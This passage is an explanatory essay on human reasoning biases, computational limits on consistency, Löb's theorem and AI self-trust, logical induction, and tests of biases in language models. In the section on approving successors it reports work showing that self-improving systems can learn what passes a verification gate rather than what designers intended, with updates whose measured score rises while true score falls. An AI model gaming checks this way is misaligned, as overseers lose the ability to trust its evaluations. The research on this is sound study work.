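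Stanovich and West looked for evidence about which norm is right. They reasoned that if a norm suits a problem, people who understand the problem better should be more likely to follow it. In their version of the Linda problem, the 29 students who obeyed the conjunction rule scored on average 82 points higher on the SAT, an American college entrance test, than the 121 who broke it. Students who solved an abstract version of the selection task also had higher scores. These results count against the idea that people give the usual answers because they read the question more cleverly.

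But their method gave an awkward result for a problem like the mammogram one. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. The problem says that the person was picked at random, so a positive result means about a 2% chance of disease. Yet the students who gave answers above 90% had higher test scores than those who gave answers below 10%. Stanovich and West took this as a possible sign that the norm was wrong for the problem, but since 2% is correct, the result mainly shows that able students can share a mistake.

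Other psychologists have proposed more general solutions. Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans would stop using norms to study how people think, though they accept that anyone trying to improve thinking needs them. Edward Stupple and Linden Ball would keep norms that take account of people's goals and limits. Dewey's simpler solution is that the instructions for a well-designed task already determine what counts as a correct answer.

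Dewey's proposal works well for the cards, since Wason asked what would show whether the rule was true. It works less well for Linda, because the instructions contain the ambiguous word "probable". It also helps less in designing a general-purpose machine, because a person who asks whether a story is "probable" may want a mathematical probability or an opinion on whether the story makes sense, and seldom says which.

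### Mistakes that almost nobody defends

Some findings hardly depend on how people read the question:

- **Anchoring on a random number.** Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.
- **Hindsight bias.** Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had people forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. People later tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events that they believed had happened.
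- **Outcome bias.** Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated a surgeon's decision to operate as worse if the patient died, even when the surgeon had known exactly the same facts.

A wheel of fortune carries no information about Africa, and a written forecast shows what somebody predicted. The patient's death can be evidence about the decision if it suggests that the surgeon overlooked a danger, but Baron and Hershey told people everything the surgeon knew. People also tend to accept correction in clear cases. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 24 doctors their conjunction errors, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

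A machine can avoid all of these mistakes with little computation, for example by ignoring a number spun on a wheel or looking up its old forecasts in a file. Full consistency takes much more computation.

### Why perfect consistency costs too much

*Why Ideal Epistemology?*, a paper on standards for belief, compares two uses of "ought". Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But if it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both are true, because only the second takes her situation as fixed. In the same way, an unlimited reasoner ought to have perfectly coherent beliefs, while a limited one ought to do the best it can with the time and memory it has.

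The philosopher Christopher Cherniak illustrated in the 1980s how quickly those limits matter. One way to check whether a set of beliefs is consistent is to write out a truth table. Each row gives one combination of "true" and "false" for the basic statements, and the beliefs are consistent if they all come out true in at least one row. Two independent statements need four rows, three need eight, and 138 need

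2¹³⁸ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁴¹

Cherniak imagined a computer that could check each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. It would still need about 60 billion years, more than four times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more statements in the same time.

A program doesn't have to check every row, however. It can stop as soon as it finds two beliefs that contradict each other. Modern programs use many such shortcuts and often solve problems with thousands of statements, but nobody has found a method that is fast in every case.

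Replacing beliefs with probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. A *Bayesian network* stores probabilities compactly, using a diagram in which arrows show which facts directly affect others. For 30 yes-or-no facts, a full list of probabilities would have over a billion entries. If at most three others directly affect each fact, a network needs no more than 240.

The network saves memory, but computing with it can still take too long. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in these networks is *NP-hard*. This means that a method that was fast for every network could also be used to quickly solve every problem whose answers are easy to check. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

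Cherniak's example of a set of beliefs shows why the problem is so hard. Suppose a separate fair coin toss decides whether each basic statement is true. Those statements determine whether each belief is true, and a final fact is true if all the beliefs are true and false otherwise. The final fact has a probability above zero exactly when the beliefs are consistent. So anyone who could always calculate that probability quickly could also quickly check any set of beliefs for consistency.

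Accepting approximate answers doesn't always make inference in a Bayesian network tractable. Answering "50%" to every question guarantees an error of at most 50 percentage points. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even a slightly better guarantee, such as an error of at most 49 points, is NP-hard when the question includes evidence. Without evidence, a program can simulate the network many times and count the results. With evidence, it has to discard every simulation that disagrees with what it observed, and if the evidence is very unlikely, almost none will be left.

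These results concern the worst case. Unless most computer scientists are wrong, a designer can't promise quick, accurate answers for every possible network. The results don't show that the networks people use are hard to solve. If the arrows form a simple tree, for example, a program can calculate exact answers quickly.

A finite reasoner has to make some mistakes, but that doesn't mean that any particular human bias is unavoidable. For example, it can avoid the conjunction error in the Linda problem with a single comparison.

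### The best use of limited time

If perfect reasoning takes too much computation, a designer needs another standard. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people look for options that are good enough, which he called *satisficing*. Someone selling a house can set an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it, without predicting every offer that might come later. Simon called this approach to decisions *bounded rationality*. It is realistic, but it doesn't determine how good an option has to be.

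In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave a precise answer by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is *bounded optimal* if it has the highest expected value in a given environment among all the programs a given machine can run.

One of their examples was a machine that sorts mail. Suppose one program reads 99% of addresses correctly but takes three seconds per letter, and another reads 95% correctly in one second. If a letter arrives every two seconds, the slower program can process only two thirds of them, so it sorts 66% of the mail correctly, while the faster program sorts 95%. The less accurate program is therefore the better choice. On a machine twice as fast, the slower program would take only a second and a half per letter and could keep up, so the designer should switch to it.

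Under this standard, the designer still has to find the best program, which may take far longer than running it, and that program is best only for the environment the designer had in mind.

*Resource rationality* applies the same idea to people, treating an apparent bias as possibly the best use of limited time and computation. Falk Lieder, Tom Griffiths and colleagues used it to explain anchoring, which researchers have also reported in language models.

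Suppose somebody asks you when George Washington was first elected president. You may not know, but you know that the United States declared independence in 1776 and that the election came later. So you start from 1776 and adjust. The correct answer is 1789, so your first guess is 13 years too early. Say that each step of further thought halves the remaining error, and that the time it takes is as bad for you as being wrong by one more year:

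| Steps of thought | Remaining error (years) | Cost of thinking | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 2 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 3 | 4.63 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 4 | 4.81 |

The third step is worth taking because it reduces the error by 1.63 years, but a fourth would reduce it by only 0.81 years, too little to justify taking it. A reasoner should therefore stop after three steps, even though its answer is still more than a year and a half too close to the starting point.

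In the model by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, each step is a small random change that the reasoner tends to keep if it makes the guess more plausible. The reasoner can't see how large its error is, so it takes the number of steps that works best on average for questions of that kind. A worse starting point therefore leaves a larger bias. If each step halved the error, someone who began 26 years off would still be off by 3.25 years after three steps.

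Two experiments tested the account's prediction that people adjust less when the penalty for taking time is high and more when the penalty for errors is high, and the results matched it. This is good evidence that people control how far they adjust, but weaker evidence that the whole bias is rational. The model explains why people stop adjusting too soon, but not why they start from a number on a wheel of fortune. A machine with no more time than a person could still choose a better starting point.

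### When a biased rule predicts better

Even a reasoner with unlimited time may do better with a bias if it has little data. "Bias" has a statistical meaning here. Imagine that a learner makes the same kind of estimate many times, each time from a new sample. Its *bias* is the difference between its average estimate and the truth, and its *variance* is the average squared distance of its estimates from their own average. *Noise* is the unpredictability that would remain even if the learner knew the truth. For predictions of a new observation,

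expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

The first two terms come from squaring the error. If the estimate is *g*, its average is *m* and the truth is *t*, then the error is g − t = (g − m) + (m − t). Squaring the right-hand side gives (g − m)², whose average is the variance, (m − t)², which is the squared bias, and 2(g − m)(m − t), which averages to zero because the deviations of *g* above and below *m* cancel out.

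The urn of red and white balls shows how the terms trade off. Suppose each draw has a 40% chance of being red. One learner estimates this chance as the fraction of red balls so far, r/n. The other uses Carnap's rule with k = 100, which amounts to adding 100 imaginary balls of each colour, so its estimates stay close to 50%. The errors below are in ten-thousandths, and the noise is 2,400 in every row:

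| Draws seen | Learner | Bias² | Variance | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | Fraction so far | 0 | 267 | 267 |
| 9 | Carnap, k = 100 | 92 | 0.5 | 92 |
| 900 | Fraction so far | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 900 | Carnap, k = 100 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 5.1 |

After nine draws, the biased learner's estimate is much better, because the unbiased learner overreacts to random variation. After 900 draws, the unbiased learner's estimate is better. The bias also has to fit the true chance of red. If that chance were 10%, the biased learner, which uses Carnap's rule, would have almost fifteen times the other learner's error after nine draws.

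Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton used this trade-off in 2009 to defend simple human rules of thumb. One of these rules, *take-the-best*, can be used to guess which of two German cities is larger. A person using it checks clues, such as whether each city is a state capital or has a team in the top football league, starting with the most reliable. They stop at the first clue on which the cities differ and ignore the rest.

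Jean Czerlinski and colleagues compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every clue a weight, on 20 real data sets. Regression was right slightly more often on the examples used to set the weights, by 77% to 75%, but take-the-best was right more often on new examples, by 71% to 68%. With few examples, the regression weights partly reflected chance. Take-the-best has more bias, but its variance is low enough to make up for it.

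Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed in 2018 that take-the-best is equivalent to a Bayesian method with an infinitely strong prior, while ordinary regression corresponds to having no prior. In their simulations, priors of medium strength did better than either extreme. So a machine that has enough computing power for the calculation should usually give the weaker clues less weight instead of ignoring them.

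This kind of bias is not necessarily a cognitive bias. Carnap's rule is coherent, and someone with good reason to expect a chance near 50% would violate the norms of probability by ignoring that expectation.

### What a faster machine could shed

A faster machine could drop biases that come from stopping early. If each step of thought about Washington's election took a tenth as long, seven steps would be worth taking, and the remaining error would fall from more than a year and a half to about five weeks. With enough speed and memory, a machine could also compare conjunctions with their parts and keep an exact record of its forecasts, if its designers made it do so.

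A faster machine would still face hard cases of consistency checking, because extra speed only slightly increases the size of the problems that known methods can solve. It would probably also have more beliefs to check. A person asking about Linda could still mean either of two things by "probable", and extra speed wouldn't help the machine tell which one they meant.

Computation also can't replace missing data. A machine that has seen nine balls can calculate the consequences of any prior exactly, but it still needs a prior to decide how much of the pattern in those nine draws is chance.

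## Can a reasoner establish that its own reasoning is sound?

A machine that can't check every consequence of its rules would need a general proof that the rules are sound. The proof that comes with Lean's con-leche kernel falls short of this because it assumes that set theory is consistent. The developers could only have replaced this assumption with another one that Lean can't prove, because of two theorems in logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 and Martin Löb in 1955.

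### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Both theorems apply to *Peano arithmetic* (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and to any stronger system whose axioms a program can list. Gödel encoded proofs as numbers, so a statement about numbers can express "there is a PA proof of P". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes this statement as □P. This statement can appear in PA's own proofs, whereas "⊢ P" is a statement made outside PA that PA proves P.

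- **Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:** if PA is consistent, then it is not the case that ⊢ not □False. In words, a consistent PA can't prove that it has no proof of False.
- **Löb's theorem:** if ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P. In words, if PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA also proves P itself.

For a system to prove "whatever I prove is true", it would have to prove □P → P ("if P is provable, then P") for every statement P. When P is the statement False, this is □False → False, and by Löb's theorem a system that proves it also proves False. Only an inconsistent system can do this. Levine notes that Gödel's theorem is this special case of Löb's theorem, because "if False is provable, then False" is another way of writing "False isn't provable".

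The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then P". Gödel's encoding makes such a sentence possible. Suppose that PA proves □P → P.

1. By definition, L implies □L → P.
2. So a proof of L and a proof of □L together yield a proof of P. PA can verify this: if □L and □□L, then □P.
3. If L has a proof, PA can check that proof, so □L implies □□L. With step 2, this gives □L → □P.
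4. PA also has □P → P, so □L → P.
5. Step 4 is L itself, so PA has now proved L.
6. PA can check this proof too, which gives □L. Applying step 4 gives P.

So PA can prove "if PA proves P, then P is true" only for statements it already proves, so the assurance adds nothing. If PA proved its own consistency, that would show it is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, systems like PA can prove their own consistency only if they are inconsistent, in which case they can prove every statement.

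None of this is evidence that PA is inconsistent. Set theory proves that PA is consistent, but people who rely on that proof have to trust set theory.

Some logicians think Gödel's formula is not the only way to express consistency. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, treats the consistency of PA as an infinite series of claims, one for each derivation D, that D contains no contradiction. A *selector proof* consists of a method that turns any D into a proof of the claim about D, and a proof that the method always works. Artemov gives a selector proof of PA's consistency and formalises it in PA. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends the approach to set theory, but the result cannot be turned into a proof of the single consistency sentence, which Gödel's theorem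 rules out. According to *Provability of Consistency* (2026), selector proofs add no new theorems to PA.

They don't let a machine establish that its own reasoning is sound. PA can prove that, for every D, it has a proof that D is free of contradictions. To conclude that every D is free of contradictions, the machine would have to assume that what PA proves is true.

### Approving a successor

Suppose a machine runs a factory and takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. It is considering handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that the machine can't simply work out everything the successor would do, because then the successor wouldn't be any smarter. It has to argue in general terms:

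- The successor will take an action only if it has proved that the action is safe.
- Whatever the successor proves is true.
- So whatever the successor does will be safe.

If the successor uses the same axioms as the machine, "whatever the successor proves is true" means the same as "whatever I prove is true", which a consistent machine can't prove. Soares and Fallenstein call this the *Löbian obstacle*. It also arises without a redesign, because a machine deciding whether to leave itself running overnight needs the same premise about itself.

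One way around the obstacle is to give the parent stronger axioms than the child. PA+1 is PA plus the assumption that whatever PA proves is true. A machine that uses PA+1 can approve one that uses PA, a machine that uses PA+2 can approve one that uses PA+1, and so on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff discussed this approach in 2013. Each generation can prove less than its parent, however, and a line of machines that starts with PA+10 runs out of added assumptions after ten handovers.

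Restricting the machine to short proofs doesn't clearly help, because logicians have also studied a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of P may have to be than the proof of □P → P. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) instead gives up exact self-verification and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, so it doesn't cover the time after that period.

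Engineers usually test a new version of a program instead of proving that it is safe. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved a limit on this too. In their simplest case, a program is good if it outputs 1, and the current program outputs 0. A *gate* examines each proposed replacement and must always either accept or reject it. Somebody can then write a replacement that runs the gate on its own code and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

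| Gate's verdict | Replacement's output | Gate's mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | 0 | It accepted a program that is no better |
| Reject | 1 | It rejected an improvement |

A gate that tosses coins and is right at least two thirds of the time can't exist either, because another program could try every sequence of tosses and adopt the more common verdict. That program would be a gate that never errs, which is impossible.

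A gate can still be perfectly safe if it rejects everything it can't verify, but then it will miss some improvements. It can avoid both unsafe approvals and missed improvements if it judges only what programs do within a fixed time, and only on a finite list of proposals, but then it is reliable only about the score measured within that time. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this limited score rises every time while the true score falls.

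### Trust without proof

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the Löbian obstacle needs a special solution. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he treats the value of a successor as an ordinary empirical quantity. A machine that estimates such quantities as well as people do won't predictably overrate its successors. People have no axiom of self-trust either. Christiano thinks they trust their judgment as far as it has proved trustworthy. He thinks a machine should likewise treat its own opinions like those of a wise colleague, as evidence that other evidence can override.

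He adds that older versions can watch newer ones at work, and that few handovers are needed. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than thirteen times as productive, so the concern is tens of risky changes rather than billions.

On the other side, *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says real machines are unlikely to rely only on proofs and defends formal proof as the best available model of abstract reasoning about successors. But Soares and Fallenstein, who worked at MIRI, think it would be risky to delegate such an important task to a machine before people understand what it involves.

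Christiano's case for ordinary testing also assumes that AI design generally has no adversary searching for the rare input on which a check fails. Moser and colleagues disagree, saying that systems that propose updates routinely learn what passes the check instead of what the designers wanted. If that is right, a good record on past tests is weaker evidence than Christiano supposed.

Probability removes part of the obstacle. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, although Soares and Fallenstein report that many similar obstacles reappeared in early probabilistic logics. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves that certain expected-utility maximisers would never strictly prefer to modify themselves. One of the proofs assumes that whenever a whole policy looks at least as good as the agent's own, each action in it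 does too. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since the agent trusts its decisions because the theorem assumes that it considers them good.

### Why a coherent reasoner can't be unsure of a theorem

Christiano's approach requires a machine to reason well about claims it hasn't proved, which the usual theory of probability doesn't cover. In October 2026 a mathematician could sensibly have been 60% confident of the Riemann hypothesis, but the axioms of probability don't allow this. They require B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. The standard axioms of mathematics implied the hypothesis even before the proof in November showed that they did, so anyone coherent who was certain of those axioms would already have been certain of the hypothesis.

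Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the gap with a box that contains an elaborate machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Standard probability theory lets a reasoner be unsure which machine is in the box. But the theory assumes that a reasoner who knows exactly how the machine works also knows which chute the ball will come out of, however long this would take to calculate. Uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows is called *logical uncertainty*.

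More computing power wouldn't make a machine coherent about all of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) explains that a program giving every theorem of Peano arithmetic a probability of 1 would need to determine which sentences are theorems, and no program can do this in every case.

### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard that a program can meet. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in each mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents on day *n* means the reasoner is 60% confident in the sentence that day. A slow process publishes more theorems every day.

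*Traders* are programs that use the prices to choose which shares to buy or sell. They can run for longer each day, but their running time must be polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that fits the theorems published so far. A trader *exploits* the market if, across these valuations, its losses never exceed some fixed amount but its gains have no limit. A market that no such trader can exploit is a *logical inductor*.

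Suppose the market always prices "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells these shares collects 20 cents per share and pays out about 10 cents on average. The trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk by capping how many bets are open at once. A logical inductor's prices must therefore approach 10 cents, unless a fast program can predict the digits better than chance.

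The logical induction criterion weakens the rule against Dutch books. A bookmaker who knows a theorem can make a sure profit from somebody who doesn't, so only a reasoner who knew every theorem would be safe from all bookmakers. A logical inductor only has to avoid unlimited losses to bookmakers whose strategies can be computed quickly.

Prices could also lead to a paradox of self-reference. A sentence could be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. At 40 cents it would be true, so traders should buy it, and at 60 cents it would be false, so they should sell. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices, so that the trader does neither at some price in between. Their algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day,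 and looks for prices at which this large trader has nothing to gain.

They prove that any logical inductor has several useful properties:

- Its prices settle down, and the final prices are coherent.
- If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the prices of those theorems approach $1 as the series goes on, even if the proofs take far longer to find.
- Pick any computable function f, however fast it grows. The price on day *n* of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches $1, provided that PA is in fact consistent.
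- It comes to trust its future beliefs. Roughly, if it assumes that it will price a claim above 80 cents on some later day, its confidence in the claim on that assumption is at least about 80%.

This self-trust resembles the □P → P that Löb's theorem rules out, but it is approximate and holds only in the long run. The price of the general statement "PA is consistent" never approaches $1, because PA can't prove or disprove it. A logical inductor also assumes that the published theorems are true, so it can't detect a false axiom that never leads to a contradiction.

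Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses computing power very inefficiently, has no way to choose which questions to work on, and may take an extremely long time to reach good prices. It would still be a logical inductor if its prices for the first billion days were replaced with nonsense, because traders can make only a finite profit from a finite run of mistakes. Logical induction therefore supports Christiano in principle, by showing that a program can trust its future reasoning without paradox, but it can't certify a particular machine's beliefs on a given day.

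### Justifying rules by using them

We can also ask whether a reasoner has any good reason, short of a proof, to rely on its most basic rules. Hume argued that people can defend induction only by induction. Deduction has the same problem. Someone might defend the toy kernel's Apply rule by pointing out that whenever "if P, then Q" and P are both true, Q is true. But to get from this general fact to a particular Q, they have to reason "if both are true, Q is true; both are true; so Q is true", which itself uses Apply. Philosophers call such a defence *rule-circular* because it uses the rule it is meant to support, though it doesn't assume its conclusion as a premise.

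Bad rules can pass this test. An inductive example is the gambler's rule of expecting the opposite of what has usually happened. A deductive example is *affirming the consequent*, the fallacy of inferring P from "if P, then Q" and Q. A reasoner who follows this rule can argue, "If my rule is reliable, then grass is green. Grass is green. Therefore, my rule is reliable."

Nelson Goodman thought in 1955 that rules of inference are justified if they fit well with practice, and that they need no deeper foundation. John Rawls later called this kind of fit reflective equilibrium. But the gambler can reach equilibrium too, by accepting both the rule and every bet that follows from it. Goodman's account describes well how people revise their rules, but by its standard a community of such gamblers is as justified as everyone else.

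Around 2000, Paul Boghossian allowed rule-circular arguments only for certain rules. In his view, nobody can have the concept "if" without being disposed to reason by Apply, so people may use that rule before they have justified it. This deals quite well with the reasoner who affirms the consequent. Someone who *only* ever inferred P from "if P, then Q" and Q would probably mean "if Q, then P" by those words, and would then be reasoning validly. Someone who also inferred Q from "if P, then Q" and P would seem to mean "if and only if". On that reading, "my rule is reliable if and only if grass is green" needs support that the colour of grass doesn't provide.

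Williamson objects that experts can understand "if" and still reject Apply. The philosopher Vann McGee, for example, argued in 1985 that the rule fails for some sentences with one "if" inside another. Boghossian's defence also doesn't help much against the gambler, who can mean what everybody else means by "red", "black" and "next spin" and still bet on the wrong colour.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a reasoner can only examine its rules with the mind it already has, and should use all of that mind's abilities to do so. He accepted that a mind with the gambler's rule would endorse itself, and that he had no argument that would change that mind. He didn't see this as a reason to give up his own rules, since a reasoner with no rules couldn't examine anything.

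This is the most useful of the three views for a designer, because self-examination can reveal faults even if it can't prove that there are none. For example, the rule "believe only what you can prove" fails by its own standard, since nobody can prove it. Psychologists also discovered base-rate neglect even though they are prone to it themselves. But if a machine endorses its own rules, that is only weak evidence that they are good, since the gambler would do the same.

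Christiano considers a related danger in the Arbital essay, that the first AI might reject some good pattern of reasoning and then design successors that reject it too. He expects an effective reasoner to recover the pattern, because it will accept whatever leads to correct predictions. This reply is convincing for the gambler's rule, which would keep a machine from becoming effective, but less so for rules that haven't yet made a difference to any prediction. For example, a machine that expects all emeralds to be grue will predict their colour as well as any other machine until 2030.

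## Do today's language models show human biases?

A reasoner's approval of its own rules is weak evidence that they are good, so others have to test it. Psychologists discovered human biases by giving people problems to solve, and researchers now test language models the same way. The results depend heavily on the type of error. The best models show almost no belief bias on simple syllogisms. But irrelevant numbers still pull models' estimates towards them, and a user's wrong guess can keep a model from finding the right answer. On some other tests, models lean in the opposite direction from people.

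A model's answer to a famous puzzle such as the Linda problem is weak evidence of whether the model is biased, because its training text probably contains both the puzzle and the solution. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) found that the latest models no longer made the usual mistakes on classic tests, but suspected that the models were recognising the tests. The most informative experiments therefore use new problems or disguise old ones.

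### Belief bias

In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2026), Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025. They started with 40 syllogisms, such as "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk", which is valid but unbelievable. They made three more versions of each: one with the premises swapped, one with the key words replaced by nonsense such as "blargs" and "zimons", and one with both changes.

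Their measure compares accuracy on arguments where logic and belief agree (valid with a believable conclusion, or invalid with an unbelievable one) with accuracy on arguments where they conflict. A reasoner with belief bias does better when they agree. The students whom Evans and colleagues tested in 1983 scored 92% when logic and belief agreed and 27% when they conflicted, a gap of 65 points. The models' average gap was 10.8 points, and for the best models it was about 1.

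The larger gaps are hard to interpret because the measure counts nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 "agree" arguments are invalid, while 58 of the 78 "conflict" arguments are valid. A program that always answered "invalid" would score 78% on the "agree" arguments and 26% on the "conflict" arguments, a gap of 52 points without any belief bias. To correct for this, the last column of this table gives the gap for an imaginary program that ignores content but accepts valid and invalid arguments as often as the model did.

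| Model | Valid arguments accepted | Accuracy, agree | Accuracy, conflict | Gap | Gap from answering habits alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 82.0% | 35.2% | +46.9 | +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 85.3% | 53.6% | +31.6 | +23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98.6% | +1.4 | +1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99% | 99.2% | 98.4% | +0.8 | +1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 | −25 |

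Llama 3.2 3B had the largest gap, but nearly all of it comes from rejecting almost every argument. Gemma 3 27B probably has some ordinary belief bias, even though its negative gap looks like the reverse. It accepted far too many arguments, which alone would have made the gap even more negative. The problem hardly affects the best models, because they made so few mistakes of any kind. Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, also judged 98% of the syllogisms correctly by itself in the SemEval contest.

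Belief also affects how models reason about rules. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested five older models, including GPT-4o, on inferences about obligation and permission. GPT-4o was right 94% of the time when the statements fitted common sense ("It is not obligatory to eat breakfast"), but only 72% when they didn't ("It is not obligatory to care for your children"). They report one exception, Phi-4, which did better on statements that defy common sense. This seems to be an error in their table, because Phi-4's percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems and match its overall score only if the two figures are swapped. If so, all five models did better when the statements fitted common sense.

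Some of the models' "errors" on this test are debatable. In the answer key, "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o rejected the inference because "can choose to" suggests that the person may also decline, which is a reasonable reading.

Progress on syllogisms may not extend to other biases. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that models' "sociocognitive" biases amplify human ones and get stronger from one generation to the next. The syllogism results concern only logical form, so they are compatible with this claim.

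### Puzzles with misleading answers

Avena and colleagues tested models from eight companies, all current in early 2026, on two sets of probability problems, running each model with and without its reasoning mode. The models averaged 96% on 50 textbook exercises but only 59% on 20 problems with counterintuitive answers, although these needed no advanced mathematics. The best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, reached 84%. Nobody gave the same 20 problems to people, but the problems were likely to mislead them, so 59% may be better than most people would do.

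Disguising a well-known puzzle cut language models' performance by more than 20%. One of the disguised puzzles was an altered version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors and animals are behind the other two. You choose a door, the host opens another door that he knows hides an animal, and you may switch to the remaining one. You should switch, because the remaining door hides the car two times in three.

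In the new version, you want one particular sheep, the "golden" one. The other doors hide a car and an ordinary sheep. The host can't tell the sheep apart, and randomly opens one of the other doors that hide a sheep. You see the ordinary sheep. Should you switch? Imagine 600 games:

- In 200 you chose the golden sheep, so the host always shows the ordinary one.
- In 200 you chose the ordinary sheep, so the host always shows the golden one.
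- In 200 you chose the car, so the host shows the ordinary sheep in about 100.

You see the ordinary sheep in 300 games, and in 200 of those you already have the golden one, so you should keep your door. Several models answered "switch", which is correct only for the famous puzzle. People who get the original wrong usually think that switching makes no difference, so the models' mistake isn't the usual human one and seems to come from too much familiarity with the original.

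The models were also easy to mislead. Accuracy fell by 11% relative to its earlier level when the prompt included a wrong answer as the user's opinion, and by 34% when it included a wrong answer with an argument that another model had written. Reasoning modes did not clearly protect against these suggestions, though they had helped considerably on the counterintuitive problems themselves.

### Does more thinking reduce bias?

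Reasoning modes may help with puzzles because a puzzle has a correct answer that a model can calculate. Many human biases affect judgments where there is little to calculate, such as how much a company should spend on a project. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six such biases using 12,350 calls to seven models from around 2025, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek R1.

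Each of the 30 items is a short story about a manager's decision, with 7 or 11 numbered options. A control version leaves out the feature that is supposed to cause the bias, and a treatment version includes it. Each model answered each version ten times. The bias score is

score = ± (average option in treatment − average option in control) ÷ (number of options − 1)

with the sign chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. Suppose the average answer on an 11-option scale rises from 5.0 to 6.6 when the story mentions a high but irrelevant number. The score for anchoring is then 1.6 ÷ 10 = 0.16, which happens to be close to the models' actual average.

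| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | Stay too close to a number they have just seen | +0.16 | +0.11 to +0.22 |
| Framing | Choose differently if outcomes are described as losses instead of gains | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 |
| Loss aversion | Give losses more weight than equal gains | −0.59 | −0.91 to +0.03 |
| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 |
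| Escalation of commitment | Continue a failing project because of past investment | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.03 |
| Availability | Judge events likelier if examples come easily to mind | −0.04 | −0.07 to +0.01 |

All seven models showed anchoring in the same direction as humans. On framing, loss aversion, confirmation and escalation, all seven went in the opposite direction. But only the anchoring and framing results passed Kraishan's significance tests, because there were just five stories for each bias. Thousands of calls to the models can show very precisely how they respond to those five stories, but provide little evidence of how they would respond to others.

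It is also unclear whether all the reversals are errors. Kraishan treats any difference between the two versions as sensitivity to something irrelevant, but also suggests that a reasoner who maximised expected value would produce the loss-aversion result. If so, the ideal score on those stories isn't zero, and the models may be right to change their answers.

More thinking didn't reliably reduce any of the biases. The reasoning models' bias scores were slightly larger in absolute value than those of similar models without reasoning, though the difference could easily be due to chance. No model's bias reliably shrank as it wrote more. But the amount of thinking varied less than planned. Kraishan set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens at every limit, and Claude averaged only 620 at the highest. DeepSeek R1 and the Qwen3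 reasoning model often exceeded the lowest limit. The results therefore can't show what much longer deliberation would do.

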